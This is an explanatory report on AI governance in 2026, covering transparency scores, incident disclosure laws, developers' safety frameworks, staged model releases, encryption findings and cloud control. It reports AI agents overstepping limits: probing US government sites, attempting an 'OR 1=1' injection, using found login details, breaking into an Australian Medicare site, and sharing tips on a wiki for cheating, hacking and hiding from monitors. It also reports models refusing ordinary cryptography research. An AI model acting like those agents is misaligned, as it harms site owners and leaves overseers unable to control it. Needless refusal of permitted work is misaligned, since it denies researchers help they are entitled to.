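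The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives 13 developers of large general-purpose models a score out of 100 for what they disclose. Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models and what effects the models have. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The differences between companies are more informative than the fall, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scoring 14. IBM is not one of the hyperscalers, so its score probably reflects company policy more than size.

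### Anthropic's measure of its own research

Outsiders know even less about how developers use their own models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Both figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. To repeat the measurement, an outsider would need the work records, the instructions to the raters, a definition of "led", and a rule for weighing a five-minute task against a month-long project.

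Some rating errors are easier to rule out than others. Let q be the true share of work that Claude led, m the fraction of that work the raters missed, and f the fraction of human-led work they wrongly credited to Claude. Then

measured share = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

Because the measured share in February was under 1%, f can't have been much above 1% at that time. If it stayed there, false credit explains at most about one of August's 26 percentage points. But by August, more of the work was probably mixed, with a person setting the goal and Claude choosing the steps, and raters are more likely to go wrong on such cases. If f and m had both risen to 10%, the true share would have been

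(0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 20%.

The large rise since February is therefore easier to believe than the exact figure. An evaluator with access to internal data, as METR had that autumn, could have people grade a sample of the work and publish how often their grades matched the models' grades.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and data from the Census Bureau, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or reached non-public information at the SEC, which regulates financial markets. The New York Times reported that the agents had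 downloaded the Census data with login details they found online and had posted public SEC data on an internet forum, according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about credentials, which concerned only the SEC.

Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, report that the probing took place that summer and that the agencies said it exposed no private data. OpenAI found the episodes only later, while reviewing earlier incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

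*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) instead credits the discovery to Transluce, an independent research lab. The Associated Press report splits the credit. Transluce gave OpenAI new details about activity that was already partly known, and separately found an attempt to break into an Education Department website, which OpenAI was still investigating when it made its disclosure.

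Transluce's work shows how much outsiders can learn without a developer's logs. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) relied partly on a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to fetch pages. On 17 June the agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site. In one, they added the condition "OR 1=1" to a request for a single state's figures. The attack failed, but because 1 always equals 1, a badly protected database might have returned every state's records.

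More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of these matched one question in a Google benchmark, about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states, so the agents were probably trying to answer a test question and could have started hacking without being told to. But only about one request in twenty had the tag, and the evidence linking the rest to OpenAI is their similarity and timing. Cable and colleagues also couldn't explain a run of odd state codes in the 40 seconds before the attack, because they didn't have the agents' reasoning. If the agents had gone straight to the website instead of through a public archive, outsiders would probably have had no trace of them.

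In another case, OpenAI appears to have known about its agents' behaviour before the public did. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to an open German wiki, using it to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI looked at the site. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it. Days later, Satter and Seetharaman wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the company had kept such behaviour quiet for months.

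OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on in time. Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the tests continued both times. More logging would not have helped much if nobody with the authority to stop a test was responding to the alerts.

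On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing incidents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to Görgen, the list left out an agent's June break-in at the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI had learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

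### Duties to disclose, and users' privacy

Laws in two states set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives both states' time limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand records in an investigation.

| Route | When the company must act | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Lesser incidents, and any the developer has not discovered |
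| New York, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred | The same |
| FTC | When the agency demands records or testimony | Anything outside the investigation |

The shorter deadline matters once a company knows what has happened. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the Australian government. A 15-day limit would have allowed that delay, but a 72-hour limit would not.

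Neither deadline helps when a company hasn't noticed an incident. The public heard of the attempt on the Education Department's website 100 days after it happened, but the deadlines would have started only when OpenAI found out. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore has fewer incidents to report. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents, or by counting from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

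The definitions of a reportable incident are also narrow. California's covers deaths or injuries after a loss of control or a theft of weights, other catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A failed attempt to access public school statistics would almost certainly not count. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes anonymised summaries.

The FTC can ask about a much wider range of events. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices,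 so it can compare what a company told customers with what its records show. It still has to know what to ask for, and it can keep much of what it receives confidential. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from a member of Congress does not compel an answer. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not told it how often models had reached the internet without permission during training and testing.

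Privacy is a poor reason to withhold that number. Altman said OpenAI's review covered its agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation, when the company was running them for its own purposes. A report on such an incident can explain what the agents did, which systems they reached and when the company noticed, without including any customer's conversation.

Customers' conversations need more protection. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A friend or colleague may still recognise the writer from a long account of an illness or a divorce. Keeping such logs for longer would help investigators, but would also leave more for thieves to steal and litigants to request.

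The law could require developers to keep full logs of the agents they run in training and testing, and let inspectors examine those logs directly. For customers' conversations, inspectors could instead choose which categories to count, run the analysis on the company's own machines and take away only the totals. They would no longer depend on the developer's choice of categories, but they would still miss conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own chips.

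## Who decides that a model is safe enough to release

After testing, the chief executive or a small group of senior staff at a frontier developer usually decides whether to release the model to the public, following a safety framework the company wrote itself. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A few jurisdictions now require large developers to have one, but the developers still write it themselves.

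### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework sets a threshold for an ability that could cause great harm. In the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer tests new models and adds safeguards to any that reach the threshold. Anthropic's safeguards include filters that block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Executives then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

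Tests often cannot show whether a model is safe enough to release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

It is just as hard to say when safeguards are good enough. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, and someone who wants to build a weapon tries 100 different wordings. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is

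1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Out of 1,000 such people, about 95 would get an answer. Whether that is too many depends on how much the answer would help them and on how much risk the company will accept, which no test can determine.

### Who has the last word

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Staff experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the two officers approve it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

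In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a framework that also took competitors' actions into account. The table compares those versions with Anthropic's.

| Developer | Who decides | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Anthropic may argue that its model adds little to existing risk, but must publish the comparison |
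| OpenAI (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A corporate governance body that the framework does not name | Google DeepMind's use of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
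| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team | A model reaches a threshold only if it "uniquely" enables a threat, so a rival's earlier release can lower its rating |

OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. The company must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for clauses of this kind is sensible. If a rival's filter stops half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 90%, an attacker who can use either model will choose the rival's. OpenAI could then relax its filter to 60% without helping that attacker much, and legitimate researchers would face fewer refusals. But the rival might improve its filter a month later, making OpenAI's model the easier target.

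Small increases in risk also compound. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each accepts a 10% increase over the current risk as too small to matter. The total risk grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer followed its own rule. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this, but few companies have set one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

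In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a written reason for each of the 780 scores. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and a firm promise scores more than a phrase such as "may consider". The criteria have different weights, but the four areas they belong to count equally towards the overall score.

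| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
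| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The standard is deliberately high, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could close that gap without new science. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades.

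Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether 95 successful attackers in 1,000 would breach a company's policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had a veto.

The scores measure documents, and companies' practice may be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its test results, although the company promised in its framework to share them. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks at release, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

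The ranking also depends on the method. Meta ranks slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because its written commitments are more explicit. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

Developers' compute does little to explain their scores. G42 outscored Google DeepMind, whose parent owns more AI chips than any other company. A large developer can easily afford a better framework, so a poor framework mostly reflects what its managers were willing to promise.

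### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made an unusually firm promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy required a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that a careful developer who stops may leave careless ones to develop AI and lose the ability to do safety research on the newest models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to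 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The distribution of compute supports part of this reasoning. At the end of 2025 Anthropic used about a fifth of the compute of the five leading American labs, so if it had paused, the other four could have carried on with the rest. But if a leading developer paused and published its reasons, legislators and customers would have strong evidence that the danger was real.

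Anthropic made the change before the old promise had forced it to stop, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless concluded the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic followed its own procedure, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A voluntary promise is weak because the people it restrains can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

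The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

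The second condition is hard to meet. With four competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation that prompted the new policy. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that situation, as it made clear in an April revision (Anthropic, 2026).

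Later revisions gave outsiders somewhat more influence. Since late April the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers has needed the trust's approval. But employees' access to the reports narrowed. In February Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. The July version guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. This may be a reasonable precaution against leaks, but fewer employees can now check what the public version leaves out.

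The policy's threshold for automated research concerns AI that could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration.

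Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop at a threshold of this kind unless it had matching safeguards in place. The 2026 policy calls for security research, detailed logs of AI development, and more thorough tests of whether models have dangerous aims. An outside reviewer must also examine any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic can continue training in the meantime, unless it is clearly in the lead or all its competitors have shown that their models are safe.

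Eight days after the filing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

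People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are. The charge of inconsistency is easier to assess, and the company's own documents support much of it. But this doesn't mean Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. Its old framework scored 34%, the highest of the twelve, and a company that had never promised to pause could not be criticized for the same inconsistency.

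### Mythos and the choice of who goes first

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in describing Mythos as dangerously powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation supports the decision to keep the model from the public, since attackers need working exploits. The evidence gives less support to the idea that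 the selected organisations could use Mythos to find many flaws they would otherwise have missed, though they could still use exploits to show which known flaws were most urgent.

The restriction also let Anthropic decide whose software deserved early protection. A hospital or a small software company outside the programme had just as much need to find flaws in its software, and competitors of the chosen organisations could reasonably complain of an unfair disadvantage. Some organisations had to be left out, because giving the model to everyone who asked would have defeated the purpose of the restriction. But an outside body could have set the criteria, or reserved places for public services and for the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

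On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If such a system misses a dangerous request, an attacker gets the strong model's help. If it is too cautious, a defender testing their own network gets worse help than they paid for.

Anthropic had restricted access for six to ten weeks. On the earlier trend, competitors would have needed about seven months to match Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic therefore opened access well before competition would have made the restriction pointless, and relied on its safeguards for the remaining time. Customers benefited sooner, but defenders outside Glasswing had less time to prepare than the seven-month lead might have allowed.

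OpenAI made a similar choice in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It said it would release the model broadly but at first limit access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Two leading developers had therefore adopted staged access within five months. No law required it, but a third developer that released such a model to everyone at once would now have to explain why.

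A developer can release a model in stages because it controls the weights. Compute helped Anthropic build Mythos first, but a rival that received Anthropic's chips would not get the model. The rival could use the chips to train its own model and release it without restrictions, so a developer's restraint protects the public only while that developer is ahead.

Governments can also change who has access to a model. In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, lost access to the related model Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By August, the NSA had a central role in a voluntary federal programme for testing models and wanted access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official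 says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public. It does not name the models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sound. If the report is right, some releases that look like a company's own choice already depend on a secret government review.

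### What Moonshot removed from its training data

The Chinese developer Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the weights and would then have no control over how people used their copies, so any safeguard had to be part of the weights.

Moonshot therefore removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the new model's gain. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker who can retry a failed task or choose another target would still find the new model far more useful than the previous one.

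A model probably learns much of its hacking ability from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train it further on whatever was left out. This takes some compute and skill, but much less than training a model from scratch.

The model was available from 23 October and its weights from 4 November. After that, a small company in Nairobi had the same access as a large bank in New York, provided it could find the chips to run the model. Moonshot did not choose which defenders would benefit first, and attackers got the model at the same time. The safeguard did little to reduce the model's general ability. In early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

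Data removal and staged access suit different dangers. Removal affects every user, including defenders, and is permanent unless someone retrains the model. Staged access lets a developer help defenders, refuse attackers and correct mistakes later, but users have to trust the developer's choice of whom to admit.

### A private decision about public encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

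The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the private talks had been going on since the summer. In his account, the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough compute, but had not done so. If so, the danger depends partly on access to chips, because a rival or a state that learned of the weaknesses would also need a great deal of compute to exploit them.

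The case for secrecy is strong. Publishing the weaknesses would alert attackers and defenders at the same time, and replacing encryption across a bank or a hospital system takes years. Withholding the names of the weak algorithms also hurts defenders less than withholding details of an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is to adopt the new standards, whichever old algorithm is weak. Both companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

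But secrecy gave some organizations an advantage. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes, so an early warning could help it with both jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI knew which of their own systems to repair first. Banks, foreign governments and ordinary companies learned of the problem only in December, and they still don't know which systems are most exposed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the dire speculation that spread in the absence of details, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

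Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them was safer. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A small speed-up, like the one against AES, is harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

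The public has neither code nor proofs for the December findings. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but it doesn't help an engineer in Brazil decide which system to replace first.

Accounts of the government's role conflict. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley (2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*) adds that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) reports that the agency has disputed such accounts.

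Customers already face limits on what models will help them do. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promised new safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes that models had begun refusing to help academic colleagues with ordinary cryptography research, including some work they would readily have helped with weeks earlier. He fears that such limits could let the NSA stifle independent research without a new law. The companies' own argument partly supports him. They note that encryption earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Both points apply to university researchers as well as to the companies' own.

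In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often gives the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before publishing. Encryption needs a longer period, but the same principle could apply. The joint statement sets no date for publication and names no outside body that could set one, so for now the two companies and the US government will decide when everyone else learns which encryption is weak.

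## Who controls access to clouds and models

Once a model is on the market, its developer decides who may use it and for what. The cloud company that rents chips to the developer could set conditions of its own. In 2026 a dispute over military use tested whether a government can override a developer's limits.

### Landlords, investors and rivals

Several of the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic are also their investors, resellers and competitors. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and trains its own models. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while developing rival models.

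When a cloud company resells a developer's models, the developer loses control of part of the business. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. OpenAI has no operational control over those chips.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies revised their contract for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describe the main changes.

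| Term | Before | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales of OpenAI's models | Microsoft had an exclusive right | OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI on resold models | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, tied to technical progress | The same share through 2030, with a cap on the total |

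New products still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

An unusual clause in the October 2025 terms required OpenAI to share its revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Large sums therefore depended on how a private panel interpreted a term that researchers have never agreed on. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* explains that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. Neither company now has that reason to argue about the definition.

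Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. In January 2026 it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or roughly $280 billion. That makes it hard for Microsoft to cut OpenAI off. OpenAI has also signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon, which weakens any one provider's threat to withdraw service.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

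Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how little security a tenant can have, because SpaceX's Grok models compete with Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that the site gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and allowed it to raise customers' usage limits. According to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had added only Colossus 1 since then, losing it would remove about 18% of its capacity.

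SpaceX and Musk have given conflicting accounts of Anthropic's lease. SpaceX told investors in a regulatory filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, and that either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk then said that SpaceX had committed to only six months (The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*). He said the 90-day cancellation right begins after the first 180 days and that SpaceX had asked for the short term (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

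The notice period matters more for bargaining power than the end date. Three years at the full price would cost about $45 billion, but a company that can leave on 90 days' notice is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that "we might need it back at some point", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX’s Data Center*.

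Suppose a tenant loses a share s of its compute and needs T months from the day of notice to replace it. With three months' notice, it loses

s × (T − 3)/12

of a year's compute. If s is 18% and T is nine months, that is 9%. If SpaceX took six months to find another tenant, it would lose $7.5 billion in rent. During a shortage of chips, the landlord finds a new tenant quickly and the old tenant struggles to find a new site. In a glut these positions reverse, and the landlord is the one that has to worry about the 90 days.

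### Has a landlord ever dictated a safety rule?

In posts quoted by Willison, Musk said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", and that it reserved the right to take the compute back depending on what their AI did. He also wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he "was impressed".

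This condition on conduct is very vague. Musk named no test Anthropic had to pass or safeguard it had to adopt. SpaceX hardly needs the condition if it can end the lease without giving a reason. Anthropic runs the risk that SpaceX, a competitor, could present a commercial decision as a judgement about safety, and the lease terms reported so far would not require SpaceX to justify that claim.

No cloud company is publicly known to have used its control of chips to make a frontier developer adopt or drop a particular safety rule. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since most cloud contracts are secret. A developer might also avoid a policy because it expects its cloud provider to object, in which case there would be no instruction to find.

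In one known case, a cloud provider bypassed a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's prior review. Microsoft could do this because it had both a copy of the model and the machines to run it.

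Cloud companies have enforced their rules against customers outside AI development. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, on about a day's notice, because it judged that Parler was failing to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler was offline for about a month. A frontier AI developer is a far more valuable customer, and this probably protects it from being cut off more than any term in its contract does.

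### Terms of use as private rules

Developers have used their power over customers much more openly. Their terms of use typically ban certain uses, such as fraud or weapons development, and forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The terms also limit service to certain countries and allow the developer to close accounts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls such terms private governance when they set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. It notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities and does not make every private business decision grounds for a rights claim. A customer who loses an account usually has to rely on the contract the developer wrote.

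In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf was a start-up that made a popular coding tool, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company, Cognition, bought it.

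Windsurf depended on Claude and had broken no safety rule when Anthropic cut its access. Anthropic competed with Windsurf's likely buyer, and the shortage of chips gave it a second reason to drop Windsurf. Any start-up that builds on Claude now has to consider how Anthropic would react to a sale.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, which had been using Claude through the API. The company told *Wired* that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing services. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is valuable because rivals have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. However, Anthropic decides what counts as an evaluation.

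A developer's regional limits on access to its models can amount to a private foreign policy. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services, wherever they operate, if firms from unsupported regions such as China owned more than 50% of them, directly or indirectly. A Singapore start-up 60% owned by a Chinese parent lost access, while one with a 40% Chinese shareholder could keep it. US export controls at that time restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not require American developers to refuse such customers.

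In 2025 Microsoft enforced its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, against a state's military. In August the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit was using. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

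As of early 2024, Sastry and colleagues had seen little sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends. Microsoft's later decision enforced a norm on a government customer, but only after journalists had exposed the customer's use of its services and employees had protested. One company's refusal also has limited effect when the customer can switch providers. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

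### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

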